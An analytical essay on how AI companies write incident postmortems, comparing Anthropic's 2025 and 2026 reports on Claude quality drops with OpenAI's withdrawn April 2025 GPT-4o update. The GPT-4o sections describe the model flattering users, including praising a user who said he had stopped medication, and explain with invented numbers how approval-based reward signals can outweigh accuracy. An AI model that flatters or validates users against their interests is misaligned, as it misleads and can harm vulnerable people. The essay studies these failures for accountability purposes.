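# Flawed launch decisions and technical bugs in AI company postmortems: what gets disclosed and why

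## Technical faults, organizational failures and the path to a launch

A postmortem is a written account of an incident by the organization responsible for it, covering what happened, what caused it and what the organization will change. In the software industry, engineers write postmortems mainly after outages in the services they run, to prevent the same failure from happening again. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's public handbook on running large services, lists the usual triggers, which include downtime that users notice, loss of data, a release that an on-call engineer had to reverse, and a problem that the monitoring missed. Google's postmortems are internal. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether its author traced the root cause deeply enough, and then the text goes to the wider engineering team. The author is expected to explain the failure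 without blaming individuals.

AI companies have adopted the postmortem for chatbots and the models behind them, and they publish some of them for customers and the press. In these incidents, the model may flatter its users or give them wrong answers while every server runs normally. The postmortem then has to cover how that model came to be released.

### From training to rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's release path in unusually plain terms. OpenAI published it that May, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The description starts with post-training. Engineers first train a base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate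 signals may represent correctness, safety, and whether users liked the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in a single candidate model.

OpenAI next runs offline evaluations on the candidate before any user sees it. These are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Experienced model designers also talk to the candidate, in sessions that staff call "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests miss. Safety evaluations mostly cover the direct harm a malicious user could do and the model's answers on subjects like suicide and health. The company also tests its most capable models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and uses red teaming, in which testers deliberately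 attack the model. If the candidate still looks good, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns with those of other users.

Someone then has to approve the launch. OpenAI's list of checks ends at the A/B test and omits this approval; further down, the company writes only that "we" had a decision to make. After approving the GPT-4o update, OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. Staff monitored usage and feedback, and late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

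Other companies follow a similar routine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes checking Claude models with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, followed by a release to small "canary" groups before everyone else. Anthropic needs these checks even when the model has not changed, because it serves Claude on three families of chips and a software change on one of them can alter the answers.

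The most important fact about any of these checks is whether it can stop a release. A check that can is called a launch gate. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's tests for malicious use were gates, while its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mostly served to track progress over time. Engineers who keep large websites running use a stricter arrangement called an error budget. The company agrees on a tolerable amount of failure, and when a service exceeds it, new features are put on hold. Executives can often still push a launch through, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes writing a postmortem. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the budget works largely because leaders commit to it before they have a particular launch to lose.

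### Defects and decisions

A technical fault is a defect in code, configuration, infrastructure or training that caused the failure. In one case at Anthropic, a server misconfiguration made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An organizational failure is a decision, deadline, rule or gap in responsibility that let the fault arise or reach users.

The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed in cold weather. Kroll and colleagues point out that a few engineers had warned repeatedly that launching below the rockets' design temperature raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode those warnings. An explanation that covers only the seal is accurate but omits why the shuttle was launched despite the warnings.

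Four organizational failures matter most for AI releases. One is a weak launch gate. A gate is weak if it wasn't designed to look for the problem that occurred, if its measurements are too crude to detect that problem, or if a bad result doesn't stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues count safety reviews without veto power among the hazards in AI companies. People can also weaken a control after it has correctly identified a problem. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that caused it to fail.

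Overridden reviewers are a different problem, because in these cases the review did raise a concern. An override is a decision to launch despite a reviewer's objection or doubt. It need not be a mistake, since reviewers are sometimes wrong and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. But an override changes what the company can later say about the incident, because someone saw a sign of trouble and someone with more authority judged it insufficient to stop the launch.

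A missing behavior owner is harder to spot. The behavior owner is the person or team with authority over how a model behaves, including authority to stop a release. Without one, every team can do its own part properly and the model can still go out with a flaw that no one was responsible for catching. Blame then tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. After an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, though the automated system had also failed to recognize the cyclist.

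Rushed timelines are another failure. Projects that run late tend to make up time by cutting safety margins. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost the vessel. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressure in talk of an "AI race" and in test versions that companies ship as infrastructure. A deadline can also cause one of the other failures, most obviously by shortening the test that was supposed to determine whether the launch could go ahead.

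Besides technical and organizational causes, write-ups about AI can cite the model's own behavior, such as an agent misreading its instructions or pursuing the wrong goal. That explanation may be accurate, but it can end the inquiry too early, as "pilot error" can in aviation, because people designed the training that produced the behavior and other people approved the release.

### One incident, several levels

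Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and an update makes it recommend adult doses for small children. The engineers find the defect, a script that deleted patients' ages from part of the training data. The model's faulty behavior was recommending an adult dose when it was given no age, though it could have asked for the age. The offline evaluation missed the problem because all 2,000 of its questions concerned adults. A pharmacist on the testing team noticed an adult dose for a toddler and reported it, but the head of product approved the release anyway on 3 March, three days into an A/B test planned for two weeks. The company had promised the update for a trade fair on 5 March.

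Each of these is a cause, because without it the wrong doses might never have reached a parent, but each needs a different repair. Fixing the script prevents errors from that script. Adding children to the evaluation also protects users from other faults that affect children's doses, and a rule that a pharmacist's objection blocks the release would also stop faults that nobody has thought of yet. A postmortem that covered only the script would be accurate, but the next fault could reach users the same way.

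Aviation has a well-known scheme for sorting causes in this way. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), divides them into four levels. HFACS builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defense line up. Shappell and Wiegmann thought the model useful but vague about what the holes were, and developed their categories from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. One of their examples shows how little a technical fault can explain. In 1972 an airliner crashed at night in the Florida Everglades while its crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold had accidentally disengaged, and nobody was watching the altitude.

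The table sets out the four levels, with the invented case alongside.

| HFACS level | Examples in aviation | The medicine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pilot skips a checklist item or misjudges the altitude | The assistant gives an adult dose for a child |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor coordination in the cockpit | The training data lacked patients' ages |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor knows of a deficiency and lets the flight go ahead | The head of product approves the release despite the pharmacist's report |
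| Organizational influences | Time pressure, missing checks and balances, confusion about who is in charge | The trade fair shortens the test; no rule requires questions about children |

The framework fits only loosely, because Shappell and Wiegmann had tired and distracted humans in mind and the table treats the model as the pilot. The engineer who wrote the script could equally be treated as the pilot, and then deleting the ages becomes the unsafe act. The supervision and organization rows, where the four organizational failures belong, stay the same either way. Shappell and Wiegmann observed that most investigations had concentrated on the aircrew and so found most of their causes there, while errors higher up often went unnoticed for lack of a clear framework.

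Kroll and colleagues make a more basic objection, arguing that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random, when risk depends on how a system's parts fit together and accidents happen even where every component works as specified. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update describes a somewhat similar failure, in which several training changes each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the damage together. The model's levels are therefore safest to use as a list of places to look for causes, without assuming that a failure at one level leads directly to a failure at the next.

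*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) later drew on HFACS to study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It describes a chain of causes in three groups. System factors come from development and include training data, feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in the model's own behavior, as when an agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, makes a bad choice or carries out an action incorrectly. The paper uses the term "cognitive" only for analysis and does not assume that agents think as humans do.

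Ezell and colleagues mention the organizational and supervisory levels of HFACS, but most of what those levels cover is missing from their own detailed list of causes, which has no entry for an approval, a deadline or a missing owner. When they discuss the GPT-4o update, they quote OpenAI on the training changes and classify the case under system factors, but they do not mention the decision to launch, which OpenAI discusses in the same document. They do call their list incomplete, and their main concern is which technical records investigators will need.

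Two publications from 2026 argue that investigations should cover organizational decisions as well as technical faults. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) want companies to preserve records of oversight structures and of approval and escalation pathways along with technical logs, because those records may let investigators determine whether governance choices or procedural gaps contributed to an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, gives organizational decisions as much weight as technical analysis. Its model is aviation, where investigators review maintenance schedules, training and communication failures.

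### Five questions for an admission

A process admission is a company's public statement that its own organizational failure contributed to an incident. Some of these admissions are detailed and some are nearly empty. A full one covers what the company decided, when and why, which role made the decision, on what information, and against what objection. A role such as "head of product" is enough to show outsiders where the authority lay, so the admission doesn't need to include the person's name.

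The maker of the medicine assistant might publish a vague explanation, such as "Our review process did not meet the standard our users expect, and we have strengthened it." It might instead publish a full one, such as "On 3 March our head of product approved the update after three days of a planned two-week A/B test, overruling a pharmacist who had reported that the assistant gave an adult dose for a toddler, because we had promised the update for a trade fair on 5 March."

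| Question | Vague sentence | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company decide? | No answer | To release the update after a shortened test |
| When? | No answer | 3 March |
| Which role decided? | No answer | The head of product |
| On what information, against what objection? | No answer | Three days of A/B results; a pharmacist's report |
| Why? | No answer | A promise to have it ready for a trade fair |

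Both sentences are process admissions, since even the vague one concedes that the company's review fell short. But an outsider can't tell from the vague one whether, for example, the review lacked a test or reviewers ignored one. Google's engineers would probably reject it. Another Google chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, criticizes a poor sample postmortem partly because several sections give high-level summaries without the important details.

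One innocent reason decisions are harder to write up than bugs is that they are less well recorded. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools keep a version history automatically, whereas teams record decisions about changing goals and requirements in ad hoc documents at best. An engineer can look up which line of code changed and exactly when, but finding out who agreed to the release and what they had read beforehand may mean going through old messages and asking people what they remember.

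For that reason, a missing answer shows only that the company did not publish one, not that it hid a fault. The company may have kept the answer internal or never had a record. There may also have been no organizational failure to report, because even a careful launch review misses some defects. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), who classified publicly known incidents in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, wrote that people outside a company seldom know the exact causes. They found that a system's purpose is nearly always known and that how it worked can often be established, but they had to rely on expert inference for the technical cause of a failure. Approvals and deadlines are even harder for outsiders to learn about, because users can save and share a chatbot's bad answers but have no such record of the meeting that approved it. Even a company that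 answers all five questions is giving its own account, which outsiders can rarely check.

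## Software bugs and weak release checks in two Anthropic reports

Anthropic has published two long engineering reports about periods when its Claude models gave worse answers than usual, one in September 2025 and one in April 2026. The first covers only software bugs, in more technical detail than the company normally shares. The second covers a bug, a poorly tested prompt change, and a product decision that the company later called a mistake, so it shows how one company explains both a defect and a decision in the same document. In both reports, Anthropic also admits that its release checks were weak.

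### Three bugs in the servers

Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when they had become more frequent. By then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that the company was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model. On 9 September, Anthropic described two bugs in a status-page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), and wrote that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand. The full postmortem, published on 17 September, covered three bugs.

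The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and from 5 August some much shorter requests went to those servers by mistake. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of traffic across machines, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

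These percentages understate the effect on some users because the routing was "sticky": once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. The problem was much rarer on Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and almost absent on Google's. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September, a week after its status page had listed the bug as resolved. The company's account is thorough, but it doesn't explain why servers set up for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones.

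The second bug put the Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, an optimization meant to speed up the servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which also caused obvious syntax errors in code. The bug could affect Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. They then added a test for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

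The third bug involves how the software chooses Claude's next token. Claude writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. To keep out nonsense, the software picks only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Finding those tokens requires sorting by probability, and because Claude is too large for a single chip, the software has to coordinate the sorting across many chips.

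In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. At that setting, the model should always choose the most probable token. The engineers wrote a workaround. The cause turned out to be a mismatch in rounding. Claude computes its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to make them run faster. Two tokens with probabilities of, say, 0.4012 and 0.4009 can be ordered in 32 bits but are tied in 16. Steps in different formats could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list.

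In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers deployed rewritten code that fixed the rounding mismatch. They also removed the old workaround, believing it was no longer needed, but it had been hiding a different bug. The software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly, tolerating small errors among the least likely candidates. With certain model configurations and batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The symptoms depended on which operations ran just before or after and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

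Engineers confirmed the bug in the Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. They reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fit the bug. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Finally, they replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which had become much more efficient, and accepted that it was still slightly less efficient than the shortcut.

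As evidence, the report includes images of the December 2024 patch, a short program that isolates the rounding problem, and an internal Slack message with code that reproduces the top-k bug. Anthropic shared that code with the engineers who had developed the algorithm. An engineer at another company that uses the same compiler could learn something practical from these images.

### What the checks missed

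Anthropic describes the three bugs in about 920 words, including about 570 on the compiler bug, and explains in about 200 words why its checks missed them. These are hand counts that exclude headings, captions and footnotes.

The company's central admission in those 200 words is that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". A noisy evaluation gives scores that vary from run to run, so a small but real decline can look like chance variation. The evaluations also missed the decline users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

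Anthropic admitted that its pre-launch checks were too crude to detect the problem. To address this, it promised evaluations that can better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality tests on the live service, and better tools for debugging from user reports.

The admission doesn't cover individual decisions. Anthropic doesn't identify, even by role, who approved the routing setup, the TPU configuration or the rewritten code. It also doesn't describe how these changes performed in its canary releases. If the canary groups received the changes, the canary release evidently didn't raise an alarm, and its length would matter a good deal. Anthropic does explain its decision to remove the December workaround, saying that engineers thought they had solved the underlying problem. It doesn't say who reviewed the removal or what they tested first. The only individuals it names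 are the report's writer and several colleagues, in the acknowledgments.

These gaps may have an ordinary explanation, since a routine infrastructure change may need no approval beyond a colleague's code review. But outsiders can't tell from the report whether that was the case or whether an engineer asked for more testing and didn't get it.

### The complaints about Claude Code

The next wave of complaints came in spring 2026 and mostly concerned Claude Code, which reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 14 April, reported that heavy users said it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. The most widely shared complaint was an analysis on the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.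 She drew on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that between late February and early March Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing straight away, and she called it unusable for complex engineering.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub in early April and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News. He was grateful for the careful analysis but thought it probably misread some of the data. He said Anthropic had started hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen, which could make saved transcripts look as if the model had thought less. He then listed two changes that had affected how long it thought. Since 9 February the model had decided for itself how much to reason about each task,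 and in early March his team had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium, which he called a "sweet spot" for most users. When another user replied that Claude rushed to finish even on high effort, Cherny asked for a bug report so that the team could check whether this was a problem or normal variation.

Some people who replied to bcherny were unimpressed. One hadn't known about the lower default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work to it. The person who wrote the GitHub analysis objected that the advice going around, such as writing better prompts or breaking everything into tiny tasks, put the burden on users.

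Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. The next day, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and had later said that some of the changes were for their benefit. Users complained online that they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, was glad that Anthropic was trying to address the problems but called a month's wait "crummy". In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, said in the same article that developers are left guessing whether the fault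 lies in their own code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it.

Anthropic announced the lower default in the Claude Code changelog on 4 March, and Nolan reported that Cherny, replying to complaints online, said a pop-up in the product had flagged it too. People miss changelogs and dismiss pop-ups, but Anthropic didn't conceal the change. Users had a stronger complaint about the weeks that followed. When Cherny answered the GitHub analysis, a bug that Anthropic hadn't yet diagnosed was making Claude forget its own reasoning. Users who described a forgetful assistant were right, but the explanation they got was about a setting and a display option.

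### One report, three causes

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model and found that its API, the direct interface for developers, was unaffected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded in a blog entry of the same title that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort level from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Effort determines how long Claude reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and said it had reversed it on 7 April.

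Engineers introduced the bug on 26 March. The software normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. A cache makes this history cheaper to resend, but the cache expires when a session is left idle. Engineers decided that after an hour of inactivity the software should delete old reasoning once, since the cached copy would be gone and a shorter history would cost less to send. A coding mistake made the software delete the reasoning again on every later turn of the session. Claude kept working without the record of why it had taken earlier steps, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. Each request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes drained people's usage limits faster than they expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

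This bug got through several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated testing, and "dogfooding", in which employees use the product for their own work. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Engineers later ran the company's automated code reviewer on the faulty change. When given enough of the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug with the newer Opus 4.7 model but missed it with Opus 4.6.

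The third change went out on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a model that tends to be wordy. Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. It had found no regressions in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It had also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the company has since told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the intended model.

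### Counting the words

If companies describe bugs fully and decisions only briefly, a report that covers both should show the difference. Here are the lengths of the relevant passages in the April report, again counted by hand without headings.

| Cause | Words in the opening summary | Words in its own section |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort (a decision) | 72 | 309, of which 104 explain effort levels |
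| Caching bug | 69 | 525, of which about 175 cover how tests and reviews missed it |
| Prompt change | 37 | 223 |

In the summary, which most readers see first, the decision gets slightly more space than the bug. In the body, the bug gets 1.7 times as many words as the decision, and the ratio is about the same even excluding the explanation of effort levels and the passage on missed tests.

That gap could exist because a caching bug is harder to explain than a changed default, and the September report supports this explanation. The compiler bug took 570 words because readers need to understand sampling, rounding and sorting to follow the failure. The routing error, which is easy to understand, took about 200, fewer than Anthropic later gave the effort decision. Length seems to depend on how hard the subject is to explain, whether it is a bug or a decision. On this evidence, word counts alone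 don't show that a company is playing down its decisions.

However, difficulty can't explain which facts are missing. The full admission written for the invented medicine assistant covers all five questions in 48 words. A company that has already written 309 words about a decision has room to add "Our head of product approved the change" (seven words) and "nobody on the team objected" (five words).

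### Five questions for the March decision

Anthropic plainly answers two of the five questions. It decided to lower the default effort from high to medium and made the change on 4 March, though Cherny's earlier post gives the date as 3 March.

Anthropic's statement that "we reversed this decision on April 7" was true for businesses but incomplete for many of the individuals who had been complaining. Anthropic's changelog shows that on 7 April the default went back to high for Team and Enterprise customers, for developers paying through the API and for those using Claude through other companies' clouds. That list doesn't include individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. According to a copy of Anthropic's release notes, their default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rose to high in version 2.1.117, which came out around 22 April. The report's statement that all three issues were resolved as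 of 20 April, in version 2.1.116, is incomplete for the same reason.

In its report, Anthropic attributes the decision only to "we" and doesn't identify the role or team responsible, or the person who could have refused the change. Cherny had publicly defended the change as his team's work, so readers who followed the dispute could guess roughly who had authority over it.

The report only partly answers the fourth question, about information and objections. In internal tests before the change, Anthropic found that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much less delay on most tasks. It therefore knew that answers would get a little worse when it made the change. It also already knew about the delay. Its February launch post for Opus 4.6 said that high effort could add cost and latency on simpler tasks, and recommended that people who found the model overthinking turn the setting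 down to medium. In March, Anthropic made medium the default.

The April report doesn't mention whether anyone argued against this. But people at the company knew of at least one argument against it. Weeks earlier, bcherny had mentioned that one of the team's product principles was to avoid changing settings on users' behalf. He added that ideally they would have used medium from the start, and that they considered this setting important enough to change anyway, with a dialog to warn people. This is the most useful explanation anyone at Anthropic published of how the decision was made, and the April report omits it. The report also presents the setting as one users could always change, but Nolan found that Pro subscribers couldn't change it in the desktop app or in Cowork, a related product.

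Anthropic attributes the March decision to long delays, a program that looked frozen, and usage limits that people hit too soon. Many users suspected that a shortage of computing power was another reason, since a model that thinks less is cheaper to run. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand, but the company told Nolan after the report came out that its infrastructure had been "stretched", particularly at peak hours. This doesn't establish that capacity drove the decision. Saving users' allowances benefits users, but it also saves Anthropic money, and the report discusses only the benefit to users.

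In its opening summary, Anthropic says it made the caching change to reduce delays when people resumed old sessions, while the detailed section mentions the cost of resuming them. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that cost was the real motive and latency "a convenient excuse". Anthropic could have had both motives, since sending less text is faster and cheaper. But even without the bug, the feature would have discarded some of Claude's reasoning after an hour's break. Whether users would have accepted that is a product question, much like the one about effort. Anthropic explains the bug thoroughly but treats this decision as a design detail.

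### Gaps in measurement and choices

Most of the weaknesses in release checks that Anthropic admits in the two reports are measurement problems. Its evaluations were noisy or too narrow, or its employees were using a different version from the public's. OpenAI similarly admitted in 2025 that it had no evaluation for sycophancy.

Admitting that tests missed a problem does a company less harm than admitting a choice, because a company that didn't know about the problem can't have put its own interests ahead of its users'. The remedy is more testing, which engineers can start at once and no customer will oppose. The admission is also consistent with Anthropic's promise, made in both reports, that it never intentionally degrades quality. The effort decision is harder to reconcile with that promise. The model itself didn't change, so the promise holds in a narrow sense, but the company deliberately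 gave most users answers that it had measured as slightly worse. After it admitted this, people asked whose interests it had weighed.

Gaps in measurement also result from decisions. Someone chose which evaluations to run on the April prompt change and judged the results sufficient. Anthropic refers only to "a broader set of evaluations" and doesn't say whether the one that found the 3% drop existed before the launch. If it did, someone left it out, and running it would have been a matter of time and priorities. If engineers built it afterwards, the company didn't have a test for the problem at launch, which is more forgivable.

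The March decision is also the only case in either report where the release check was weak because a bad result didn't stop the launch. Tests found that the change lowered intelligence, and Anthropic released it anyway. This wasn't necessarily negligent. Companies often trade quality for speed, and a slight loss may be well worth a program that doesn't freeze. Most users kept the medium setting after Anthropic made it more visible, though some of them, like the user who lost a day's work, may not have known about it. Anthropic misjudged what people wanted, and better tests of the model would not have corrected that.

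Within a day, the company was describing this judgment differently. It told Nolan that the Claude Code issues had "specific technical causes" that it had documented in full, and her headline attributed the decline to engineering missteps. Outside engineers didn't ask for much more, either. Jethwa told LeadDev that providers should disclose what changed, when, who was affected and how they will prevent a recurrence. His list didn't include who made the decision or what evidence they had, and LeadDev concluded that the report met his standard.

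Anthropic's promised changes apply mostly to testing. A larger share of staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which they run for a while before wider release. A longer trial in March might well have brought in the complaints sooner and from fewer people. But the company hasn't published how large a loss of quality would block a change, as an error budget would require, or which role could block it. Under the new procedure, someone would still have to decide whether faster answers justify a test result of "slightly lower intelligence".

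## Overridden reviewers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort setting despite an unfavorable test result, and didn't say whether any employee had objected. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some experts inside the company who tried the new model thought its behavior was off. OpenAI released it anyway, withdrew it within days, and then disclosed that it had overridden their doubts.

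### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about the personality. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times investigation that reported this exchange, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

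Other answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former senior technologists at US federal agencies, describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". By then, many people were deliberately trying to elicit such answers, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a screenshot came from a test or from someone in trouble.

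By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it began the rollback on Monday 28 April. That day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams working on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong.

### Two posts in one week

OpenAI had published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by 30 April. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy and let users choose among several personalities. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default couldn't suit them all, which made the problem sound partly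 like a matter of taste.

Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything on its news site. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. The Georgetown brief quotes explanations from two OpenAI employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", and Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback.

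The longer post followed on 2 May. OpenAI now described a combination of training changes, the lack of any pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its decision to release the model despite the testers' doubts. It also treated the harm more seriously, writing that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

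The first post doesn't mention testers, the A/B test or a launch decision. A reader could easily have concluded that the flattery had surprised everyone, that OpenAI had chosen a poor training target, and that the remedy was a better one.

The two posts also differ on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. In the first, OpenAI mentioned these ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. In the second, it wrote that the April update had introduced them as an additional reward signal. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but OpenAI disclosed only in the second post that it had changed its training method shortly before the failure.

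### How approval came to outweigh accuracy

OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company has not published what that signal measures or how much weight each signal had, but an example with invented numbers shows how several changes can together weaken one signal.

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can reply with honest criticism or with praise. The primary reward signal gives the criticism 8 points and the praise 5. A second signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives the criticism 4 and the praise 9, because people enjoy praise. If the second signal carries 20% of the weight, criticism scores 7.2 and praise 5.8, so training still favors honesty. Above 37.5%, training favors flattery. At 40%, for example, praise scores 6.6 and criticism 6.4.

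With the same numbers, two changes can pass their tests separately and fail together. If each moves 20% of the weight from the primary signal to users' approval, criticism still scores higher after either one alone, but praise scores higher after both. OpenAI's changes also involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so not all of them shifted weight this way, but the pattern fits the company's early assessment that the changes may have done the damage in combination. OpenAI had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

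Adding the thumbs signal was also a decision, although OpenAI listed it among the "candidate improvements". The danger of training a model on human approval was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for its models, discouraged sycophancy.

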